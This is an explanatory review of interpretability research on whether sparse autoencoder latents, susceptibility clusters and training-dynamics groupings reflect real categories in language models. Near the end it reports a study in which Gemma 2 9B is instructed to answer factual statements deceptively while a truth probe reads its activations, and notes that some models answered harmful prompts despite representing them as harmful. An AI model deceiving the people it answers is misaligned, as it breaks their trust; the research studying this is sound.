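The model is Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters and gives lists of 32 numbers. Gordon and colleagues computed them for 780,000 predictions, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of The Pile. After rescaling the numbers, they linked each prediction to its 45 nearest neighbours, with heavier links between closer ones. They then looked for groups with low conductance:

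$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{\text{weight of links leaving } S}{\text{total weight of links at members of } S}$$

The formula applies to groups that hold less than half the total weight. If the links at a group's members have a total weight of 1,000, and links leading outside the group account for 100 of that, the group's conductance is 0.1. A small random set has a conductance of about 1, because almost all its links lead outside.

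The search starts at a random prediction and ranks others by how often a random walk from there visits them. It then cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest. If the best cut includes more than 99 percent of the ranked predictions, the walk is in a dense region with no clear boundary, so the algorithm rules out those predictions as starting points and tries another. It also rejects groups with fewer than 20 members.

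This produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 members. If none overlap, they hold about 498,000 of the 780,000 predictions, so more than a third belong to no cluster. The activation methods that assign everything to the nearest region can't leave anything out. Leaving some predictions out makes the clusters more believable as kinds, but it also means they don't cover everything the model predicts.

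### What the 510 clusters contain

The clusters often separate identical tokens that have different roles. Some clusters contain asterisks used for multiplication, and another contains asterisks that mark emphasis in formatted text. Opening and closing double quotation marks also fall into different clusters. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign. One cluster of closing quotation marks contains both the plain mark and the versions that include a comma or a full stop, so closing the quotation evidently affected the grouping more than ending the sentence did.

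A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters, and in most of these a single theme described more than 90 percent of the members. The random sampling makes this much better evidence than a list of top examples. But it measures only precision, and familiar categories are spread across several clusters. Capitalised words at the start of a sentence occupy at least eight clusters, and opening angle brackets in HTML occupy four.

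The clusters also depend on how the researchers alter the weights. When Gordon and colleagues used plain random noise, without favouring low loss, they found only 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. This suggests that the low-loss copies carry information about how the model works that copies altered with plain noise do not. In larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, the original clusters still had conductance well below 1. Clustering those models directly gave between 241 and 358 clusters, which the researchers attribute partly to noisier measurements.

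### Why clusters form

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by patterns in the text. They imagine a table giving the probability of every next token after every context, and break it into patterns by singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a table as a sum of simpler ones. In a small example there are three contexts, all ending in a full stop. The first always continues with a capitalised word, the second always with a new line, and the third with either, equally often. The table breaks into two patterns:

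- *Shared.* Some new unit of text begins, either a capitalised word or a new line. All three contexts have this pattern to the same degree.
- *Contrast.* A capitalised word begins instead of a new line. The first two contexts have opposite values, and the third has zero.

They then prove that the susceptibilities are a weighted sum of responses to such patterns:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\, \chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{\chi}$$

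The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how much context pattern $\alpha$ and continuation pattern $\beta$ account for $y$ following $x$, and it depends only on the text. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and $\bar{\chi}$ is a constant that makes the average zero.

A cluster forms where many predictions share one dominant pattern and the model responds strongly to it. If the model doesn't respond to a pattern, predictions that differ only in that pattern end up in the same cluster. The theory is only a possible explanation for any particular cluster, because nobody can compute the patterns for real text. Doing so would require the true probability of every continuation of every context.

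The two-skill problem recurs with this formula. Suppose the response to "ends a sentence" is (4, 0) on two components and the response to "closes a quotation" is (0, 3). A token with both patterns at strength 0.7 has the response (2.8, 2.1), ignoring the constant and the rescaling. This is 2.4 away from the plain full stops and 2.9 away from the plain quotation marks, so the token goes in the full-stop group, but only because the model responds more strongly to that pattern. Clustering activations has the same limit, since the property with the most weight determines the group.

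The theory behind these clusters describes each prediction as a sum, much as an SAE describes each activation. Gordon and colleagues suggest that finding more of the structure in larger models may require dictionary learning on the susceptibilities.

### Half the clusters match an SAE latent

If a latent and a susceptibility cluster pick out the same inputs, two very different methods support the same category. Gordon and colleagues looked for such matches using existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for each of three layers. No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used SAEs for Pythia-70M, a model five times larger.

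For each cluster, they sampled up to 30 predictions and ran the larger model on about 60 tokens of text around each one. A latent counted as on if its strength at the predicted token was at least 0.1 and among roughly the top tenth of its strengths in that text. A latent matched the cluster if it was on in at least 80 percent of the samples. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 percent) had a matching latent.

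The rule measures recall, treating the cluster as the category. To check for false firings, the researchers tested each matched latent on samples from 20 other clusters, where it was usually on less than 5 percent of the time. An average cluster contains only 0.125 percent of the predictions, so a latent with a rate that low could still be on mostly outside its own cluster.

One published match pairs a latent with a cluster of opening parentheses after function names in algebra problems. The latent was on for 93.3 percent of the sampled members and 4.3 percent of the samples from other clusters. If the cluster has the average 976 members, and if the 4.3 percent rate holds for all other predictions, the latent is on for about 911 members and 33,500 non-members, a precision of under 3 percent. Another match, for "True" and "False" as answers to mathematics problems, had rates of 90 and 0.2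 percent, which would give a precision of about 36 percent. These estimates are rough because the comparison samples gave every cluster equal weight, but a match clearly doesn't mean that the latent is on for exactly the cluster's members.

The two methods also differ in timing: a susceptibility concerns how the model predicts a token from the text before it, while the matching rule uses the latent's activation at the token itself, after the model has received it as input. A latent that fires on every opening parenthesis could therefore match a cluster of predicted parentheses even if it plays no role in predicting them. Many clusters contain a single token, so this could account for some of the matches.

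The unmatched half is equally hard to interpret. There are several possible reasons why a cluster has no match:

- *The models differ.* Pythia-70M may not represent the pattern in the same way, or may represent it outside the three layers tested.
- *Several latents share the cluster.* If one latent fires on 60 percent of the members and another on the remaining 40, they cover it completely, but neither reaches 80 percent. Feature splitting and absorption would both produce this result.
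- *The members combine patterns.* Gordon and colleagues point out that an SAE can describe a prediction with several latents, while their method gives it at most one cluster. The matching latent may belong to a different pattern from the one that decided the cluster.
- *The sample was unlucky.* With 30 samples, a latent that is really on for 85 percent of the members would fail the test about 15 percent of the time. One that is on for 75 percent would pass about 35 percent of the time.
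- *One method is wrong.* The SAE may have missed a real kind, or the cluster may not be one.

The match rate can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers warn against overinterpreting it. The comparison also runs only from clusters to latents. The 259 matches involve at most 259 of the 98,304 latents, or about 0.3 percent, and the study doesn't estimate how many of the others correspond to a cluster. It therefore provides modest evidence that a small number of latents correspond to clusters, and little evidence about latents in general.

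### Grouping examples by their loss over training

A prediction that needs two skills may improve twice during training, once as the model learns each skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use this to separate the skills. They first tried the simplest method, grouping predictions whose losses fall at similar times.

They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add pairs of three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on 5,000 output digits. Each digit needs a skill for its position, such as adding the tens. Some also need a carry, as in 47 + 35, where the 1 from 7 + 5 goes into the tens. Grouping the digits by their loss curves largely recovered the positions but not the carries. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51.4 percent of the digits needed one. A random group would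 have about the same share, since 45 percent of tens places and 49.5 percent of hundreds places receive a carry when the numbers being added have random digits.

Their solution, called POLCA, splits each change in loss by the direction in which the parameters moved. Over one short stretch of training, the part of the change on example $x$ that belongs to direction $b$ is approximately

$$\big(b \cdot \nabla L(x)\big)\,\big(b \cdot \Delta\theta\big),$$

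plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is how fast the loss on $x$ changes with movement along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the parameters that way. If the slope is −2 and the parameters moved by 0.1, the movement lowered the loss by 0.2. Adding up these contributions gives every example a separate curve for each direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions in which the loss has the highest curvature at different points in training. They then group the examples separately for each direction, leaving out outliers and any example whose loss rises along it. This handles the two-skill problem better, because a prediction whose gradient points along $a + b$ has one loss curve for $a$ and another for $b$. It can join a group for each, so the resulting categories overlap.

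| What the researchers grouped | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by POLCA directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

A hidden breakthrough is a sudden improvement after the ordinary loss curve has flattened out. The 97.3 percent is the precision of the best group and doesn't measure what share of all carries that group contains. Splitting the loss by direction also produces many more groups, so one is more likely to be pure by chance. But one of the two main directions had a group with 90 percent carries, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky group.

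The researchers also tried POLCA on a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 usable directions, a simple grammatical label fitted at least 70 percent of the members of at least one group. One direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", from similar-looking items in a list. One group's loss rose while the other's fell, which suggests that training separated them.

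Kangaslahti and colleagues tried to label the groups with short grammatical templates, so the method may have found other kinds of group that they couldn't name. They also warn that a direction can mix several concepts, just as a neuron can. The method needs frequent snapshots of the model during training and a lot of computation, and they have tested it only on small models.

### Several units per prediction

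In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) keep the idea of quanta but drop the assumption that each prediction uses only one. They predict that the loss on a task needing two units will fall in steps, and test this on an artificial task whose answer is 0 only if two hidden bits are both 1. The network has to work out each bit from a longer string. Other tasks use one of these bits but not the other.

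Before learning either bit, the network can do no better than predict 1 with a probability of three in four, which leaves a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can compute the first bit, the answer is certain when that bit is 0, but when it is 1 the answer depends on the other bit and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss is half a bit. In the example shown, the loss paused close to this level and dropped again when the network learned the shared bit.

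They then trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". For each prediction, they estimated how much every stretch of training lowered its loss through each layer. They approximated these amounts by

$$P(e,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\, \rho_q(t),$$

where $a_q(e)$ is 1 if prediction $e$ uses unit $q$ and 0 if not, and $\rho_q(t)$ is the progress due to that unit at time $t$. The formula resembles an SAE's sum, except that each unit is fully on or off for a given prediction. With 13 units, they built a simplified model that agreed with the original's top choice 84.7 percent of the time. Five of the units were on when the model predicted "forty" in 346.

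Minniti and colleagues tried to describe each of the 39 smaller parts within the units with one or two simple properties, such as the previous word or the digit's position. They chose each description on one set of predictions and tested it on another, which makes the test fairly strict. For 23 of the 39 parts, the F1 was above 0.7. But number names follow a few short rules, so good descriptions should be easier to find here than in ordinary text.

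### Whether skills are all-or-nothing

Minniti and colleagues separate two assumptions that the term "discrete skill" tends to blur. One is that the model acquires the skill suddenly, and the other is that each input either needs it or doesn't. Only the second implies a category of inputs. A model could suddenly learn to predict words for temperature and then use that skill to different degrees in different sentences. It could also gradually learn to close quotations, a skill with a sharply defined set of uses.

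Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that a breakthrough in training points to a "naturally discrete category". Their arithmetic example does involve such a category, since a digit either receives a carry or doesn't. But we know this from the rules of addition, and the sudden improvement alone wouldn't establish it.

The assumption that a model acquires each quantum suddenly is also in doubt. Michaud and colleagues call it probably their riskiest assumption. They acknowledge that smooth learning would explain gradual improvement more simply than many overlapping quanta would, and that some of the sharp drops they saw could be noise between training runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, note that a network can learn a skill partly, and that its performance can rise gradually or go up and down.

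They also found that learning one skill can affect when another is learned. They trained a network on two independent tasks, one appearing ten times as often as the other. The rarer task should have taken about ten times as long to learn but took only about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began only when the network had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues explain this as competition for updates from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Many optimisers rescale each step, so a strong signal from one task can mask a weak one from the other until the strong signal fades.

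This is a problem for grouping predictions by when they improve. Two unrelated skills may start to improve together because a third has stopped taking up the updates, and their predictions would look like one kind. POLCA reduces the risk by grouping each direction separately, but that helps only if the skills lie along different directions. In a simplified model with more skills than parameters, Liu and colleagues show that the directions must overlap, so learning one skill can help or harm another. The gradients of unrelated predictions would then have nonzero cosine similarity, which would make gradient clusters less reliable too.

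The number-naming results are the best evidence that inputs either need a skill or don't, but Minniti and colleagues built that assumption into their method by allowing $a_q(e)$ to be only 0 or 1. Close agreement with the original model shows that on-off units are a workable approximation for this task. A fairer test would let the values vary between 0 and 1 and check whether they cluster near 0 and 1. Minniti and colleagues haven't yet tried their method on natural language, where they say it is unclear whether complex skills are learned in single steps.

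## Whether the division comes from the model, the data or the training run

A latent can fire on exactly the members of a category that the model itself doesn't have. SAE training favors any pattern that recurs in the activations, and some of those patterns are already in the text. Others depend on the SAE's random initial weights. To tell these sources apart, researchers train SAEs on untrained networks, and train several SAEs on the same data with different initial weights.

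### Giraffes or neck lengths

Suppose a model draws any animal you ask for. Its first half turns the request into 50 quantities, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those quantities describe. The second half can then draw a giraffe without representing giraffes as a kind.

An SAE for the second half may still have one latent for giraffes and another for elephants. Suppose each quantity has its own perpendicular direction of length 1, and a giraffe has all 50 at strength 1. As with the colour words, merging the directions into one latent reduces the penalty, here from 50λ to √50 λ, or about 7.1λ. Requests for giraffes recur, so a giraffe latent lowers the loss. A larger dictionary might add a latent for fat giraffes. Leask and colleagues make the same point with a latent for "blue square".

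The giraffe latent could have perfect precision and recall, so that its name described the inputs correctly. The name would still be misleading about the model, because understanding how the drawing works requires knowing the 50 quantities.

The argument is weaker for real language models than for this imaginary one, because they do many unrelated things and one dictionary has to cover them all. To give each of 1,000 animals its own latent, the SAE would need 1,000 latents instead of 50, and it might lower the loss more by using the other 950 for Latin grammar or computer code. The danger is therefore greatest in large dictionaries. Training a language model to predict text also favors representing groupings that recur in the text, so a category can easily be in both the text and the model.

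The two accounts make different predictions about combinations that never occurred in training. A researcher could set the activation to a horse's attributes plus a horn. If the model works with attributes, it should draw a unicorn. If it works with stored kinds of animal, it should draw a horse, a goat or something incoherent. Similarly, lowering only the neck length in a giraffe's activation should give a short-necked giraffe if the model works with attributes.

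Reconstructing a new combination of attributes also shows whether a dictionary's latents represent attributes or whole animals. Suppose mane, hooves and horn have perpendicular directions of length 1. A horse is mane plus hooves, a goat is hooves plus horn, and a unicorn is all three. Three attribute latents reconstruct the unicorn exactly. With only a horse latent and a goat latent, the closest reconstruction is two thirds of a horse plus two thirds of a goat, with a squared error of ⅓.

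Some features may always appear together in ordinary text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. If every animal with a trunk also has large ears, for example, researchers have to write new inputs or edit activations to find out whether the model treats trunks and large ears separately.

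### Networks that have learned nothing

If sensible latents can come from the text alone, SAEs should also find them in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model
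- a model whose weights are all random numbers, with the same mean and variance as each of the trained weight matrices
- the same, but with the trained model's token vectors kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every token, so that "robin" never looks the same twice

For each SAE, they had a language model describe 100 random latents and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with fresh random vectors scored close to chance. Detection scores were also similar, and on most measures of reconstruction the randomised versions were closer to the trained model than to the control.

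Part of the explanation may be that random weights don't destroy sums. If an activation is $\sum_i f_i d_i$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_i f_i d_i = \sum_i f_i\,(W d_i).$$

The strengths stay the same and only the directions change, so an SAE may be able to recover the same sets of inputs on which each feature fires. Real networks contain nonlinear steps, but in the researchers' toy experiments, random networks with such steps preserved this kind of structure and perhaps even sharpened it. The researchers don't know whether preserving or sharpening matters more in language models.

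A latent in a random network can fire on every "robin" and nothing else. It matches a category perfectly, and a judge will find its description easy to apply. But the model has learned nothing about robins. The division comes from the text, which has a separate token for the word.

One measure did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation strength was spread over different tokens in its top examples. Entropy is 0 if a latent fires on a single token and about 2.1 if its strength is divided equally among eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as you would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

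Entropy is only a rough guide to what a model has learned. A latent for asterisks that mean multiplication would have an entropy of 0, even though a model needs context to distinguish them from asterisks that mark emphasis.

Scores for trained and random models are not always similar. Bricken and colleagues had found that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a clear gap in their smaller models, but it narrowed as the models grew. They cite a chess study led by Karvonen, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their result means that a high average score isn't evidence of learned categories, because single-token latents can produce it.

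Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping the trained model and making parts of the SAE random. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another had fixed random encoder weights, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. A third let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B, such baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. For editing facts, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs scored 0.72.

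The baselines are still partly trained. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, and two of the three versions have a fully trained encoder, which determines when latents fire. Even so, the results show that a dictionary can score well without being well learned. When activations already form distinct groups, even a random direction with a suitable threshold may pick out something people can name.

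### The same data from different starting points

Random networks help to separate the model's effect from the text's, but separating both from the effect of the SAE's own training requires more than one SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

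The latents have no natural order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired them once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, on average about 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

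The share fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies had found over 90 percent agreement on GPT-2, but with ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

Latents without a counterpart had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The closest match the pairing found in the other SAE was a latent for short groups of characters inside longer words, with a similarity of 0.10. A researcher with only the other SAE would have had little reason to suspect that the citation category existed.

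The percentage of latents that match depends heavily on how researchers count matches. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) requires two latents to be each other's nearest neighbour, with a cosine of at least 0.7, and finds matches for only 1.1 to 3.9 percent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three different counts for the same SAEs. A reported percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule and the SAE design.

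Two latents can also match in direction but fire on different categories of input. In the earlier punctuation example, the directions of the latent for all punctuation and the comma latent have a cosine of 0.82, so the two would pass the 0.7 threshold even though the first fires on three times as many marks. The "morning" latent that fires from 6 to 10 a.m. has a cosine of 0.97 with one that fires from 7 to 11.

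### Stable and unstable latents

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears in other SAEs. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. They call a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95 percent of them and unstable if it had one in at most 5 percent.

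| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

The most stable design here also reconstructs activations least accurately. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8 percent of latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable.

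The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them only slightly changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Automated descriptions of them mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents. Stable latents more often tracked phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meanings.

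Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones better than description scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although some latents still had high detection scores. Retraining an SAE with new seeds is therefore a useful check even for someone who trusts the labels.

Taken together, the unstable latents from one SAE span much the same directions as those from another, so they aren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations built from 100 known features, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers say this is one way instability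 can arise, and that it may not explain every unstable latent.

### Training SAEs to agree

Several groups have tried to make SAEs more consistent. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports more similar dictionaries across seeds for Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This method requires several training runs, and the result doesn't show that a single run could do the same.

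*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the encoder, which has to compute every strength in one quick step. Training then adjusts the directions to fit those imperfect strengths. The paper's method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the sparse strengths that best fit the current dictionary, recalculates them without the sparsity penalty so that they aren't too small, and then updates the directions. It also penalises latents that fire together while pointing in similar directions.

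In a test on artificial data where the true directions and strengths were known, a ReLU SAE with about 3,000 latents found the directions almost exactly, but its strengths had an average correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the directions and recalculating the strengths for each input raised the correlation to 0.98. So a latent can have the right direction and still respond wrongly to some inputs because of its encoder.

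ConSDL recovered both directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those with large dictionaries and very rare features, where ordinary SAEs did badly. On real activations from two vision models and two language models, it improved agreement between seeds by 17.6 percent for directions and 35.9 percent for strengths, compared with the average of six kinds of SAE. Its advantage over the best of the six will be smaller. The gain in strengths matters more here, because strengths determine firing sets.

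In the artificial data, SAEs that agreed more between seeds also recovered more of the ground truth. Across methods and settings, the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. Agreement is therefore a good sign when the activations really are sparse sums, but it isn't proof, because SAEs given the same fixed random decoder would agree perfectly on directions without having learned any. In a real case, Paulo and Belrose found that all the SAEs in Google's public Gemma collection used the same seed, so an earlier study's close matches between layers probably depended on the shared seed.

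### Comparing whole dictionaries

One-to-one matching works badly when a single latent in one SAE is split into several in another. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore compare dictionaries by optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. The places are the latents, and the quantity at each is that latent's share of its dictionary's total activation energy.

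A latent's energy is its average squared strength over the test documents. Dividing by the total for its SAE gives weights $a_j$ for one dictionary and $b_k$ for the other, each adding up to 1. Moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs

$$c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{jk}),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the similarity of their strengths across inputs. The cost is 0 if the strengths are always proportional and 2 if the latents never fire together. The plan $P$ then minimises

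$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon \sum_{j,k} P_{jk} \ln\frac{P_{jk}}{a_j b_k},$$

where all the weight has to leave every $j$ and arrive at every $k$ in the right amounts. The second sum spreads the plan out a little, which makes it easier to compute and gives a unique answer.

Suppose one SAE has a "red" latent, and another has separate latents for "red in English" and "red in French". Each fires at strength 1, and three quarters of the red words are English. The plan sends 75 percent of the "red" latent's weight to the English latent and 25 percent to the French one. The costs are 0.27 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.45. One-to-one matching would leave one of the two narrower latents without a partner. Comparing decoder directions would miss the difference if all three latents add the same "red" direction.

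In one example from trained SAEs, two latents from different SAEs both had "mom", "dad" and "my" as their top tokens. The plan sent 98.75 percent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the second's weight. The second latent's share of its dictionary's energy was therefore about 1.8 times the first's. The two latents would probably get the same name, even though the plan matches much of the second's activity to other latents.

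Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two small models trained on children's stories. They first compared five SAEs for the smallest model on stories about animals and about family. The average cost was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for family (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 0.023 to 0.030), so the SAEs agreed slightly less on the family stories. About 64 percent of the difference came from changes in how much energy each latent had, and 36 percent from changes in which latents fired together.

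The absolute costs are harder to interpret, because the spreading term gives even an SAE compared with itself a cost above zero. The difference between topics also didn't carry over to the three larger models, where the intervals all included zero with ten seeds per model.

Across the larger models, weak latents contributed more than their share of the disagreement. The lowest-energy latents, which together had about 10 percent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the disagreement, while the strongest, which had half the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 percent. This fits the finding that unstable latents matter less to the model, but it also suggests that latents for rare categories will often be unstable, since they usually have low energy. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar in artificial data where some features were much rarer than others. Three of their four SAE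 designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones.

### Whether different dictionaries can all be right

A common reply is that SAEs disagree because there are many good ways to describe the same activations. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents and called them "different but equally valid decompositions". Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing activation space, without assuming that it lists the features the model uses.

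Disagreement alone can't show that several dictionaries are right. In the artificial tests, only one dictionary was correct, and SAEs with different seeds disagreed because they had failed to find it. The reply is still right that equally accurate dictionaries can differ, as the "red" latents do, and the unstable latents in GPT-2 do span similar directions each time.

Even when the reply is true, it leaves the borders between categories arbitrary. A country can have postal districts and voting districts that both cover all its land, but neither set of borders is then a feature of the landscape. The edges of the "morning" latent are arbitrary in the same way, because they could just as well lie an hour later.

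Claims about what the activations contain don't depend on which SAE is trained. If the activations separate birds from everything else, for example, a probe can check that. Claims about a group of latents, such as one that covers the hours of the day, also hold across SAEs when every dictionary has such a group, even if the boundaries between individual latents differ. A latent with high measured precision and recall is still a good detector, although the measurements apply only to that latent in that SAE.

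A claim that a boundary comes from the model needs more evidence. The same firing set should reappear with new seeds, and preferably with other kinds of SAE, but not in a random network. Clustering methods need a similar check, because the regions of Exemplar Partitioning can change with the order of the text. The giraffe latent could pass all these tests, because giraffes recur in the data whatever the seed, and grouping different descriptions of them requires a trained model. Only the edited activations would show that the drawing depends on 50 attributes.

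The number of latents doesn't show how many categories a model has, and a missing latent doesn't show that the model lacks a category. Training with one seed produced a latent for the Supreme Court citations, while training with another produced no counterpart, although the model was the same.

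## Whether the model uses the category

The name "birds" can make three different claims about a latent:

- *The latent tracks birds.* It has high precision and recall on bird sentences.
- *The activations contain the category.* A probe can tell bird sentences from the rest, even if no single latent can.
- *The output depends on the category.* The model would answer differently if its activations held different information about birds.

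If a latent fires on exactly the sentences about birds, the model's activations must distinguish those sentences from others, because the latent's strength is calculated from the activations. But the model may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Removing, adding and exchanging

There are three common ways to change an activation $x$ using latent $i$, which has strength $f_i(x)$ and decoder direction $d_i$:

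$$x - f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad x + s\,d_i, \qquad x + \big(f_i(x') - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i.$$

An experimenter can remove the latent's contribution, add a chosen amount $s$ along the latent's direction, or replace the contribution with the one the latent makes on another input $x'$. In the toy SAE, the roast chicken's activation is (0.9, 0.5) and the "bird" latent has strength 0.8 along (1, 0). Removing the latent's contribution gives (0.1, 0.5). Replacing it with the contribution from a sentence where the latent has strength 0.3 gives (0.4, 0.5). The rest of the network then runs on the changed activation.

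An exchange sets the latent to a strength it has on some input, whereas adding a large amount can result in an activation that the model never produces on its own. All three changes affect only one latent's contribution, unlike replacing the whole activation with a centroid.

The comparison has to exclude the SAE's reconstruction errors, which would otherwise account for part of any effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) compares the reconstruction without a latent to the full reconstruction rather than to the original activation.

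Any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output, so the test also needs controls. Researchers can make a random change of the same size to see how much of the effect comes from size alone. They can also check whether the effect is specific by looking at unrelated outputs. Removing a "bird" latent should make "feathers" less likely but should not change the answer to a sum. Removing a latent does nothing where it is off, so to test inputs outside the category, researchers can remove it where it fires by mistake or add it where it is off. They also have to check that the model still produces sensible text.

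### Information that doesn't decide the output

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents that a probe relies on also affect the model's answers. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to deceptively answer "True" or "False" to factual statements, and used a probe for truth on its activations at layer 20. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent's strength. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings, though this is more than the two or three expected by chance.

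Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing equal numbers of latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random latents flipped about 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The probe-only latents shifted the probe's own reading almost five times as much as the shared ones did.

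The comparison favored the shared latents, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output. When they chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent versus 8.5 percent. The random control is also weak. It matches the number of latents removed but not the size of the change, and most of the 16,384 latents are off at any given token, so removing those changes nothing.

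The result still shows that alignment with a probe is a poor way to pick influential latents. The 16 best-aligned latents flipped 6.1 percent of the answers, while 16 chosen by both alignment and how strongly they fired flipped 17.6 percent.

In a sample of 800 statements, removing the 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model's accuracy didn't improve. These latents push the model towards saying "True", so a name such as "honesty" would be wrong even though they affect the output.

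Sometimes a model's activations clearly contain a category, but its output doesn't reflect it. Rumbelow looked at the harmful prompts that two instruction-tuned models had answered. Most still lay in regions that contained only harmful prompts: 32 of 34 (94 percent) for Gemma 2 2B and 75 of 78 (96 percent) for Llama 3.1 8B. These shares are only slightly below those for all harmful prompts, so knowing that a prompt is in a harmful region is little help in predicting whether the model will refuse it.

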